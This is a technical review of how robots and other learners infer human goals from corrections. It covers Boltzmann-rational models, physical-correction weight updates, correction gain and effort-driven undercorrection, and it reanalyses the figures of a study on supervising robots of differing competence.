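# Systematic biases in human corrections and their effect on the goals machines learn

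## How a machine infers a goal from a correction

In learning from corrections, a person changes a machine's behaviour or output, and a program treats the change as evidence about the person's goal. In the standard example, a robot arm is moving a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, and it carries the mug so high that the mug would break if it slipped. A person sitting beside the arm pushes it down by hand. The robot's software then has to infer from that push what the person wants.

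Conventional control software has long treated a person's push as a disturbance and learned nothing from it. A robot arm carrying a mug gives way while the person pushes, then returns to its planned path once they let go, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug is on the table. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the push as a correction instead. People usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. If the robot's path was the best one for the goal in its software, then the goal must be wrong too, and the push is information about how to fix it.

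One push fits many goals. The push that lowered the mug may also have tilted it or brought it nearer to a laptop. The distance it lowered the mug may be exactly what the person wanted, or just as far as they could be bothered to push.

A *correction* is a change a person makes to a machine's behaviour or output to improve it. A correction to a text, a label or a drawing is called an *edit*. The person is the *corrector*, and the system that infers a goal is the *learner*. A *feature* is a number describing one aspect of a behaviour, such as a mug's height above the table or its angle. A *reward function* is a formula that scores behaviours. In this literature it is usually a weighted sum of features, so finding the weights means finding the goal. The learner has no access to the person's own reward function, so it works from an estimate, the *inferred goal*.

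### A correction starts from the machine's own output

Corrections are one of several kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task, often by steering the robot through it. In a pairwise preference, the machine shows two behaviours and the person picks one. In a rating, the person scores a single behaviour. Bıyık (2025) writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that expert demonstrations carry a lot of information but are slow and expensive to collect, while pairwise preferences and ratings are easy to give but carry so little information that a robot may need many more of them.

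In a correction, as in a demonstration, the person supplies new behaviour, but a correction responds to something the machine has already done. If the robot had carried the mug at 15 cm instead of 30 cm, the same person with the same wishes would have pushed less, or not at all. So a correction reflects both what the person wants and what the machine proposed, and the learner has to separate the two.

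Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, divide most earlier work into two groups. One treats the corrected behaviour as a new demonstration of what the person wants. The other treats it as a preference, inferring only that the person likes the corrected behaviour better than the original. Suppose the person pushes the mug from 30 cm down to 20 cm. On the demonstration reading, they want it at 20 cm. On the preference reading, they like 20 cm better than 30 cm, so their ideal height could be anything below 25 cm if they dislike too high and too low equally.

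The preference reading has a long history. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) based their theory on users who return something slightly better than what the system gave them, though not necessarily the best possible. Their examples include a reader who fixes some of the words in a machine translation and a searcher who clicks on the second and fourth results. They tested the idea on recorded web searches by 16 students, moving the results each student clicked to the top of the list. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied the approach to robot arms. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) still used it in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, where they trained on 876 corrections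 from 120 people and assumed only that each corrected path was more acceptable than the plan it replaced.

### Noise, bias and Boltzmann rationality

Nobody pushes a robot arm to the exact millimetre, so a learner has to account for human error. Whether the errors are random or systematic matters a great deal. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that "varies in an unpredictable manner" over repeated measurements. Random error is generally taken to average zero, and systematic error is the rest of the error.

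If the person wants the mug at 10 cm and each push typically lands 3 cm off, sometimes high and sometimes low, the errors are noise, and the average of 100 independent pushes will be off by only about 0.3 cm. If the pushes instead tend to stop 4 cm too high, the average will be near 14 cm after 100 pushes and still near 14 cm after 10,000. This is *bias*, a regular departure of people's corrections from what they want, and more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

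A learner that mistakes bias for noise can infer the opposite of a person's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value. In another example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

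Most learners nonetheless use a model in which errors are a kind of noise. *Boltzmann rationality* is the assumption that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here C is the set of options open to the person, c is the option they chose, and r(c) is the reward of that option. The sum runs over every option c′ in C, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

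A person chooses between a low path for the mug, with reward 1, and a high path, with reward 0. At β = 0.5, the person picks the low path with probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or about 62%. At β = 5, the probability is 99.3%.

The learner uses the same probabilities to infer what the person wants. Suppose it starts out undecided between the person liking the low path (rewards 1 and 0, as above) and liking the high path (rewards 0 and 1), then sees them choose the low one. If it assumes β = 5, it becomes 99.3% confident that they like low paths. If it assumes β = 0.5, it becomes only 62% confident, and it would need to see ten such choices in a row to reach 99.3%.

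*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies this formula by deriving it from the assumption that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average, while assuming as little else as possible. But whenever β is above zero, the formula makes the best option the most probable one. So if the reward function scores only the mug's final height, no value of β describes a person who regularly stops 4 cm too high. Lowering β makes the learner less confident but gives it no information about which way the person errs.

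Researchers have written better models of people's errors for particular biases, but *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) argues that people are so complicated that any bias a designer assumes will inevitably be somewhat wrong.

### What the person could have done instead

The formula also contains C, the set of options, which somebody has to specify. Jeon and colleagues centre their account of feedback on this set. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice, and what the learner can infer depends on what else the person could have chosen.

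For a pairwise preference, the choice set is explicit and contains the two behaviours on the screen. For most other feedback it is implicit. Someone who gives a demonstration has, in principle, chosen from all possible paths. Someone who hits the off switch could have left the robot alone, so the learner can infer that they preferred stopping it to letting it continue. For a physical correction, the choice set contains every displacement of the arm the person could have made. The learner also needs a *grounding function* to translate each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function scores whole paths and a shove specifies only a displacement of the arm.

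The two readings of a correction differ in what they include in C. If C contains only the original path and the corrected one, then a person who chose 20 cm over 30 cm could still consider 10 cm ideal. If C contains every height the person could have pushed the arm to, then they also passed up 10 cm, which the learner treats as evidence against it. That inference is wrong if the person stopped early because the arm was stiff.

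Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that implicit choice sets are risky, because the learner may get them wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet in the same shop. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

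They then simulated the problem with demonstrations in small grid worlds, giving the robot and the simulated person different choice sets. The median loss of performance was zero in every category of mismatch, but some cases were very bad. The worst came from a category in which the two sets only partly overlapped and the best option was in the robot's set but not the person's. At the extreme, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. The figures don't carry over directly to pushes, because these experiments used demonstrations. But the same mechanism applies, since a person correcting a robot can also overlook an option or be unable to reach it.

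### From a push to new weights

The method that Bajcsy and colleagues introduced for physical corrections puts these pieces together. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the fullest version. It starts from a reward function with two parts:

r = θ · φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

The state x is the robot's position and velocity. The robot's motors apply the force u_R and the person applies u_H (strictly, both are torques at the joints). The list φ (phi) holds the features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and θ (theta) holds their weights. The product θ · φ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The last term penalizes human effort, where ‖u_H‖² is the squared size of the person's push and λ (lambda) is the *effort cost*, which weights the work of correcting relative to the benefit of a better result. Only the person knows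 θ.

In principle the robot could now apply the Boltzmann formula to the push itself, asking how likely this force would be under each possible θ. That takes far too long to compute while someone is leaning on the arm. So the method first converts the push into an *intended trajectory*, a guess at the whole path the person would have liked:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U_H

The robot's planned path is ξ_R (xi) and the intended one is ξ_H. U_H records the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so its inverse A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly forwards and backwards in time. μ (mu) sets how strongly the path bends. The start and end of the path stay fixed. Without these links, a single point would jump to where the hand moved it and the rest would not move.

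The method then assumes that people produce intended trajectories in Boltzmann fashion. A path is more probable the higher its reward under θ, and less probable the further it departs from the robot's plan, because departing takes effort. After some approximation, finding the most probable θ comes down to one line:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Φ (capital phi) is the total of each feature along a path, and α (alpha) is a learning rate that controls how far one correction moves the weights. The weight on a feature goes up if the corrected path has more of that feature than the original, and down if it has less.

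Here is one update with invented numbers. The goal has two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup. Each feature's total along the path is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5.

| Feature | Original path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 |
| Uprightness of cup | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 |

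Under the old weights, the original path scored 0.47 and the corrected path 0.46, so the robot carried the mug high. Under the new weights, the scores are 0.465 and 0.54. The robot replans with the new weights and carries the mug lower for the rest of the task, ideally without another push. Because the push happened to tilt the mug, the update also slightly reduced the weight on keeping it upright. Losey and colleagues offer a variant that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which here would leave that weight unchanged.

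The effort penalty doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the final rule when one solves for the best θ. As a result, the update makes no allowance for a push that ended early because the person disliked pushing, even though the model includes that dislike.

The method worked in its inventors' tests. Losey and colleagues had ten people correct a seven-jointed robot arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and steering it away from a laptop. Participants needed significantly less force and time to correct the learning robot than one that treated pushes as disturbances. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, though they did not find it more predictable. The conditions were easy, since all ten participants had technical backgrounds and the goal in each task had only two features, both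 already included in the robot's model.

The update has the same form as the "preference perceptron" of Shivaswamy and Joachims, who analysed the case where the user's utility is a weighted sum of features. They proved that if every correction captures at least some fixed share of the available improvement, the average gap between the system's outputs and the best possible ones shrinks towards zero over successive rounds, even if the system doesn't know the share. The upper bound on this gap falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so a user who captures a tenth of the available improvement needs 100 times as many rounds to get the same bound as one who captures all of it. The theorem covers only the quality of the outputs, so the learned weights may still differ from the person's.

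More recent work keeps this basic approach but uses extra evidence to narrow down what a correction means. Wang and colleagues use the moment at which a person steps in. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, address the problem that one push changes many features at once. Their robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the objects around it until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion is fixed, only the moved object can explain the change. In one test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop with a harmless cup beside it. None of their models could identify the laptop as the object that mattered from corrections to the robot's path, but one learned roughly the right thing from edits to the scene. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves, so it is still unclear how ordinary users would respond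 to this method.

### Correction gain

It is useful to have a single number for how far a correction goes. Put the machine's output and the person's ideal on a line, with the machine at x0, the ideal at x* and the corrected output at x1. The *correction gain* is the share of the machine's error that one correction removes:

g = (x1 − x0) / (x* − x0)

Suppose the mug is at 30 cm and the person wants it at 10 cm. If they push it to 20 cm, the gain is g = (20 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.5. A gain of 1 means the correction is exact. Pushing the mug down to 5 cm would give a gain of 1.25, and pushing it in the wrong direction would give a negative gain.

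The gain is similar to the "share of the available improvement" in the coactive theorem, but the gain is measured in distance and the share in utility. If the person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error, a gain of 0.5 captures 75% of the possible improvement. A gain of 1.5 captures the same amount, because it overshoots the target by as much as a gain of 0.5 falls short.

Measuring the gain requires knowing x*. Experimenters can know it by assigning the goal, as Losey and colleagues did when they showed participants the path to aim for. A learner in someone's kitchen can observe only x0 and x1. A push from 30 cm to 20 cm could come from a person who wants 20 cm and has a gain of 1, one who wants 10 cm and has a gain of 0.5, or one who wants 25 cm and has a gain of 2. The update rule above has no term for the gain.

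People depart from exact correction in regular ways. If their gains instead scattered randomly around 1, the departures would matter little in the long run. People stop short because correcting takes effort (undercorrection), go too far (overshoot), and shift their judgement towards the machine's output (anchoring). They also alter features they never meant to touch (unintended changes), leave some errors alone (missed corrections), "fix" things that were already right (unnecessary corrections), and correct differently as they tire.

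## Effort and corrections that stop short

Pushing a robot arm or rewriting a paragraph takes effort. Someone who minds that effort can be expected to correct too little, even if they know exactly what they want, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The gain and the threshold

As before, the machine's output is at x0, the person's ideal is at x*, and the person moves the output to x1. Suppose they dislike the error that remains and also dislike moving the output, and that both costs grow with the square of the distance. They then choose x1 to minimise

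(x* − x1)² + λ(x1 − x0)²

where λ is the effort cost. Setting the derivative with respect to x1 to zero gives x* − x1 = λ(x1 − x0). At the best stopping point, then, the remaining error is λ times the distance moved. Solving for that distance gives x1 − x0 = (x* − x0)/(1 + λ), so the correction gain is

g = 1/(1 + λ)

When λ is 0, effort carries no penalty and the correction is exact. At λ = 1 the person makes half the needed correction, and at λ = 3 a quarter. Someone with λ = 1 who wants the mug at 10 cm and finds it at 30 cm will push it to 20 cm. Their total penalty is 200, made up of 100 for the remaining error and 100 for effort. It would be 400 if they pushed the mug all the way to 10 cm or left it at 30 cm.

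Some of the work doesn't depend on the size of the correction: walking over to the robot, taking hold of the arm, opening the file. Call this fixed cost c. Leaving an error of size e costs e². Correcting it by the best amount costs λe²/(1 + λ) + c. The person comes out ahead only if e²/(1 + λ) is larger than c, which means that they act only if

e > √(c(1 + λ))

This is the *correction threshold*. With λ = 1 and c = 2, the gain is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.

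| Error at the start | Cost of leaving it | Cost of the best correction | What the person does | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.125 | Nothing | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6.5 | Moves it by 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 34 | Moves it by 4 | 4 |

The first two rows end with the same error, although the person corrected only one of the outputs. This person never makes a correction smaller than 1, because only errors larger than 2 are worth correcting, and they remove half of each.

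The gain is constant because the effort term is squared. If effort instead increases by a fixed amount k for each unit of distance, the person stops when the remaining error is k/2, wherever the machine started. With k = 4, they stop 2 short, so their gain is 0.5 for an error of 4 and 0.9 for an error of 20. They ignore errors below 2, even if making a correction takes no fixed effort. A learner that assumes one gain for all corrections therefore also makes an assumption about how effort grows with distance.

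The squared form has support from research on movement. *Computational neurorehabilitation*, a review of models of recovery after injury, uses the cost αe² + βu² to describe how people adapt their reaches to an unfamiliar environment, such as a robot pushing on the hand. Here e is the error, u is the effort, and α and β are their weights. If effort is measured by distance, this is the cost function above with λ = β/α. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a similar trade-off in a model of people walking with robotic assistance, and *Articulatory effort modulates speech adaptation to auditory perturbations* extends the idea to speech.

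Minimising effort doesn't always mean stopping short. When a force pushes the hand off course, the least tiring reach can begin with a slight over-correction. Izawa and colleagues found this, and *Bridging Dynamical Systems and Optimal Trajectory Approaches to Speech Motor Control* reports the same result in simulated jaw movements. The formula for g applies when going further takes more work.

Researchers who study motor learning face the same problem as a robot in a kitchen when they try to judge how much a person has learned by how much error the person leaves. *Learning vs. minding* points out that someone who leaves a larger error may have learned just as much as others but be accepting less accuracy to save effort or time.

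### Why fast reaches land short

The best-studied case of stopping short is the quick reach towards a target. A first, preplanned movement covers most of the distance, and a smaller second movement corrects the remaining error. Moving faster takes larger forces, which make the landing point more variable, so some first movements miss.

Two theories differ on where people aim that first movement. In the *optimized submovement model*, which Meyer and colleagues proposed in 1988, people aim at the centre of the target because that puts the most landings inside it. In the *time-and-energy minimization model* of Elliott and colleagues, people aim short when they expect to miss some of the time, because stopping and reversing the hand after an overshoot takes more time and energy than continuing forward after an undershoot.

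As a simplified example of the second theory, suppose each centimetre of overshoot is three times as bad as a centimetre of undershoot. The person then does best by overshooting on only a quarter of attempts. If landing points follow a bell curve, this means aiming about 0.67 cm short when the standard deviation is 1 cm, but only 0.07 cm short when it is 0.1 cm. Someone with a perfectly steady hand would aim at the target itself, whereas in the effort model above they would still stop halfway.

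The theory predicts that people will aim shorter when reaching down than when reaching up, because reversing after a downward overshoot means lifting the arm against gravity. Earlier experiments had found this difference. Roberts (2020), in *Energy minimization within target-directed aiming*, tested whether it depends on how much an overshoot matters. Sixteen people touched squares on an upright screen as quickly and accurately as they could. The squares were 16 cm apart and either 5 mm or 20 mm wide. Each trial began with a reach up or down to the middle square. The trial then either ended or required a second reach, which continued in the same direction or went back. Participants knew in advance which it would be.

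Roberts expected the difference between downward and upward movements to disappear when the target was large, because a miss is less likely and there is less reason to guard against one. Roberts also expected it to disappear when a second movement was still to come, because a small error on the first should matter less.

People landed shorter when aiming down than when aiming up, and shorter for small targets than for large ones. Contrary to prediction, the gap between down and up did not change significantly with the size of the target or the number of movements. With large targets, downward reaches took longer overall than upward ones even though the task demanded little precision, so caution seemed to slow people down.

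Roberts reads the results as strong support for energy minimization. The main effects fit that theory, but the missing interactions are harder to explain, since a person who weighed the extra effort of an overshoot against its likelihood should have been less cautious when the target was four times as wide. With only 16 participants, the experiment may have missed a modest interaction. People may also aim short partly out of habit. If so, a learner can't work out someone's gain from the physical effort of the current correction.

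The effect of target size is also in dispute. In 2017, Slifkin and Eder found the opposite pattern, with people landing near the centre of small targets and short of the centre of large ones, and took this as support for the optimized submovement model. Roberts notes that they measured where the movement ended, while his own study focused on the first part of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because his participants' final positions also fell shorter for small targets. Another difference is that Slifkin and Eder's largest targets were about 8 cm wide, so a person could save effort by stopping just inside the near edge.

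A rival explanation is that people stop short because they misjudge where their hand is. In several experiments, people who could not see their moving hand thought it had travelled further than it had. Someone who makes this mistake while reaching for a target will stop too early. Cameron, de la Malla and López-Moliner (2014), in *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information*, trace the error to timing. The brain combines sight with *proprioception*, the felt position of the limbs, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. They estimate that the felt signal arrives 40 to 50 milliseconds before the visual one. When people can't see the hand, the combined estimate shifts towards the felt signal, which places the hand further along its path.

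A lead of 50 milliseconds puts the two signals 2.5 cm apart when the hand moves at 50 cm per second, but only 1 mm apart at 2 cm per second. So the account predicts the largest errors when the hand is fast and out of sight. The evidence for it is mixed, since in one experiment people who stopped at a signal underestimated how far their hand had travelled. A delay also doesn't explain why people land shorter going down than going up, unless they also move faster going down.

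The two accounts have different implications for a learner. A person who is saving effort may know the mug is still too high and say so if asked. Someone who has misjudged where their hand is believes the correction is finished, and will notice the error only when they look.

### When effort changes the judgement

Effort can limit how far a person goes in correcting something, and several experiments suggest that it can also affect what they think is wrong. The discussion so far has treated their view of what is wrong as fixed.

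Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017), in *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, showed people a cloud of dots in which some drifted left or right together while the rest moved at random. People answered "left" by moving a handle with the left hand and "right" by moving another with the right. In the first experiment, with ten people, the left handle became slightly stiffer each time they used it, until its resistance was 1.8 times that of the right one. The researchers excluded anyone who clearly noticed the change. By the end, the share of dots drifting left had to be 4.3 percentage points higher than before for people to be equally likely to answer "left" or "right".

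This might mean only that people were avoiding the stiff handle. To test this, the researchers had 14 new participants alternate between answering by hand and answering aloud. The stiff handle shifted their manual answers by about 7 points and their spoken answers by 3, although speaking had become no harder. In a further experiment, the researchers asked whether any dots were drifting in a named direction, and people answered yes or no aloud. They became more reluctant to report motion towards the side with the stiff handle, which rules out a simple aversion to the word "left".

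The researchers then used a standard model of decisions to find where the bias arose. In this model, evidence for each answer accumulates until the total reaches one of two limits, and the person gives the matching answer. Effort could either distort the evidence or start the total closer to the easy answer. A shifted starting point fitted the choices and response times from the manual trials much better. So people probably saw the dots as before but needed more evidence to give the answer that took more effort. The effect on spoken answers lasted only roughly 9 to 16 seconds.

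In *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions*, Marcos, Cos and colleagues (2015) found a similar bias without adding any resistance. They arranged the targets so that the arm's mechanics made one reach easier than the other. People favoured the answer with the easier reach as if an extra 6.6% of the dots were moving that way. To discourage guessing, the researchers included a "give up" target that took less effort to reach than either answer. However, the main analysis covered only seven people and left out an eighth who had shown no preference for easy movements in an earlier test.

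The bias appears even when people can see that one option takes more effort. Assarioti, van Beers and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions*, placed one answer button 15.4 cm from the starting point and the other 38.5 cm away, in plain view, and randomly varied which side was closer. Of the 22 people judging moving dots, 20 leaned towards the closer button, as did all 23 people judging which of two striped patterns was more upright. The bias was much smaller when the buttons appeared only after the hand had started to move. Some bias remained in the dot task, which the researchers attributed to chance. In a follow-up with new participants, adding an "I don't know" button did not significantly reduce the bias, so people weren't just picking the closer button when they didn't know the answer.

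An earlier experiment by Manzone and Welsh found no such bias when people wore a resistance band that made one direction obviously harder. Assarioti and colleagues suggest that those participants may have adapted to the band, which never changed sides, or guessed its purpose and resisted its influence. The size of a person's bias in the dot task did not predict its size in the pattern task. A learner that estimates how strongly effort biases someone in one task may therefore be unable to reuse that estimate in another.

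In all these experiments, people were giving a first answer. A correction is more like changing one's mind. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*. Four highly practised people judged moving dots by reaching for one of two targets. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but the brain was still processing the last few tenths of a second of evidence. Occasionally people swerved to the other target, and most of these swerves corrected a mistake. When the targets were further apart, so that switching meant a longer detour, three of the four people swerved less often.

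In the closest motor evidence for a correction threshold, people let more of their own errors stand when fixing them took more effort. The study was small, and people rarely changed their minds, doing so on only 1–5% of trials even when switching was easiest. A force resisting the hand as it moved between the targets made no significant difference, perhaps because it was too weak.

If the same thing happens when people correct machines, effort makes them correct less of the error they see and also makes the error look smaller. Suppose the person with a gain of 0.5 and a threshold of 2 expects a hard push, and this makes every error seem 1 unit smaller. They judge an error of 5 to be 4 and move the output by 2, so their actual gain is 0.4. They judge an error of 2.8 to be 1.8, which is below their threshold, and leave it alone. Asking them whether the result is right may not help, because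 their spoken answer could carry the same bias, at least for the first several seconds. These numbers are only illustrative, because the experiments measured choices between two answers, not the perceived size of an error. The experiments also found the bias mainly where the evidence was weak, so a stiff robot arm might make someone accept a slightly tilted cup but is unlikely to make an upside-down one look fine.

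### From quick reaches to deliberate corrections

The reaches in Roberts's experiment took about half a second. Someone lowering a robot arm or redrawing an outline can take many seconds, watch the result and adjust it. Both explanations of the motor undershoot are much weaker in these cases, because a slow, visible movement has little random error to guard against and little gap between the hand's actual and perceived positions. Overshooting may also be no worse than undershooting. In a text editor, for example, one keystroke restores a word deleted by mistake.

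The general trade-off between accuracy and work could carry over, but the effort may take a different form. Moving a slider by 20 pixels is hardly more work than moving it by 10, but finding the slider and deciding to use it may take some effort. In the model, this means λ is close to 0 and c is not. With λ = 0 and c = 2, the gain is 1 and the threshold is about 1.4, so the person either fixes an error completely or ignores it. By this reasoning, undercorrection should be most common where each extra bit of improvement takes extra work, as with a stiff robot arm or a long document. Many edits also can't be made partway; a label, for example, is either changed or left as it was. In those cases, effort should affect how many errors people fix.

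Direct measurements of undercorrection in robotics are scarce. Losey and colleagues included an effort penalty in their model of the person, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) could find no earlier study that had tested whether people trade precision against effort. Their own data, reported in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, showed only a weak tendency for more forceful corrections to be more precise.

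The largest relevant dataset shows little sign of people stopping short. In the study of correction timing, Wang and colleagues analysed 3,585 physical corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes. People typically let go of the gripper very close to the right hole. But the conditions favoured precision. The goal was a visible hole, participants expected a bonus for each success, and the arm was programmed to yield to their push, so λ was probably low. Nobody knows whether the same people would have been as exact with a stiff arm, or with a goal such as "not too close to the laptop", which has no visible edge to aim for.

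Other studies show that corrections are imperfect, but not that they stop short. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their corrections were worse than full demonstrations of the task. But the study scored each action by how much it helped the robot succeed, so a low score could mean that the person stopped early, went too far or took a roundabout route.

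Sometimes people clearly correct too far. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), an operator controlled a robot remotely, with a setting that scaled their hand movements up or down. At a scale of 2, the robot reached the target area sooner but overshot and wobbled, with a typical sideways deviation of 6.5 mm. At a scale of 0.5, it approached smoothly and the deviation fell to 2.4 mm. Novices playing a robot-arm game in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) also made some corrections too large. A learner that used only the direction of each correction needed about 4 corrections to succeed, compared with about 11 for one that also used the size.

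A person may also stop once the result is acceptable, a possibility that Wang and Fitzgerald's interpretation of corrections allows. A direct test would give people a known goal, have them correct the same error on robot arms of different stiffness, and measure whether the gain falls as stiffness increases. Varying the size of the error would also show whether people leave a constant share of the error uncorrected or a constant distance.

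## Missed and unnecessary corrections

Before deciding how far to push a robot arm, a person has to decide whether to push it at all. The correction gain doesn't measure this decision, because it describes only the corrections people make. Someone with a gain of 1, who puts the mug exactly where they want it every time they touch the arm, may still leave half of the robot's mistakes uncorrected.

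In the effort model, people leave errors below a threshold uncorrected, which explains some missed corrections. But people also sometimes change something that was already right. The model can't explain this because it assumes they know how large the error is. A model that explains both mistakes has to include people's uncertainty about whether the machine is wrong.

### Silence as approval

A robot can also learn from a person who watches it and does nothing. In their 2025 study of robot supervision, Wang and colleagues describe a common assumption that a correction labels the behaviour as wrong and that the absence of a correction can count as an endorsement. Some methods apply this assumption within a single motion. In their 2026 paper on correction timing, Wang and colleagues cite one that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour by the moment when a person steps in.

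Silence is attractive as evidence because there is so much of it. If a person corrects 20 of a robot's 64 attempts, reading silence as approval turns the other 44 into free training examples. But each attempt can fall into any of four cells:

| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person leaves it alone | Justified silence | Missed correction |
| The person changes it | Unnecessary correction | Needed correction |

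The *missed correction rate* is the share of wrong outputs that people leave alone, and the *unnecessary correction rate* is the share of right outputs that they change. Silence reliably means approval only if the missed correction rate is zero.

A machine's action usually counts as right if the machine would have completed the task, which may not be all the person cares about. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people supervising a simulated robot tended to favour different actions from those the robot eventually settled on. They attribute this to tasks having several solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. Someone who moves the gripper to the other side may be expressing a real preference, even if the correction was not needed to complete the task.

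Even a careful person will make both mistakes. Suppose that a failure costs them L, that stepping in costs c and prevents the failure, and that they put the probability of failure at p. Stepping in is worthwhile when pL is greater than c, or

p > c/L

If a failure is ten times as bad as the work of a push, the person should push whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. When the chance is 20%, four out of five pushes will be unnecessary, but pushing is still the better policy. If pushing becomes so hard that it is half as bad as a failure, the person should push only when the chance of failure is above 50%. They will then make fewer unnecessary corrections and miss more of the necessary ones.

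The machine's record also matters, because it affects p. Suppose the arm drifts in a way that is twice as common before failures as before successes. Seeing the drift should raise a person's estimate of the chance of failure from 75% to 86% for a robot that fails 75% of the time, but only from 25% to 40% for one that fails 25% of the time. Someone who steps in at 50% would correct the poor robot but not the good one. So people should miss more of a good robot's failures and make more unnecessary corrections to a poor robot.

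### Supervising a good robot and a poor one

Wang and colleagues made the same two predictions, reasoning that people trust a competent robot more, and tested them with 60 people at Yale University. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could take hold of the arm at any time. The robot's plan would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes. Because the researchers had planned every motion in advance, they knew how each attempt would have ended without intervention.

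They also varied *legibility*, or how early an observer can tell where the arm is heading. Legible motions exaggerated the direction of the target. Predictable motions took a short, efficient path, and illegible ones first headed towards holes the robot did not plan to use. Ten people worked with each combination of competence and legibility.

The published results were the opposite of both predictions. People missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures and 2.8% of the good robot's. They corrected 2.0% of the attempts in which the poor robot would have succeeded, compared with 9.8% for the good robot. Legibility made no significant difference to either rate.

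Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to people's expectations. They propose that people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. With predictable motions, people stepped in when the good robot had 14% of its path left, on average, and the poor robot had less than 5%. The gap was similar with legible motions. The researchers acknowledge that their test treated every correction as independent, although each person made many, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

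A more serious problem is that the error rates don't match the paper's figures for the share of uncorrected attempts that would have failed. A learner needs this share if it treats silence as approval. The paper gives 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. The 30 people with the poor robot saw 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. If they missed 11.3% of the failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, they left 162 failures and 470 successes uncorrected, so about 26% of the uncorrected attempts would have failed. The same calculation for the good robot gives 1%.

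The most likely explanation is that the labels in the paper are on the wrong figures. If everyone in a group saw the same number of planned failures, the group's average missed correction rate must equal a whole number of missed failures divided by the total number shown to the group. The figures 4.10% and 7.08% fit, as 59 out of 1,440 and 34 out of 480, but the published missed correction rates, 11.27% and 2.81%, do not. The published rates also imply 1,287 corrections to the poor robot and 608 to the good one, but the paper lists 1,411 and 539.

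The table compares the published labels with a version that labels 4.1% and 7.1% as the missed correction rates. In that version, the other figures follow from the listed numbers of corrections.

| | Poor robot, as published | Poor robot, labels swapped | Good robot, as published | Good robot, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that people missed | 11.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 6.3% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
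| Failures among uncorrected attempts (calculated) | 26% | 12% | 1% | 2.5% |

With the labels swapped, the calculated 12% and 2.5% are close to the published 11.3% and 2.8%, and averaging over people could explain the small differences. The 9.8% figure fits less well, because the swap would make it the share of corrections to the good robot that were unnecessary, and the counts give 17% for that share. Both figures can be correct only if a few people made most of the unnecessary corrections.

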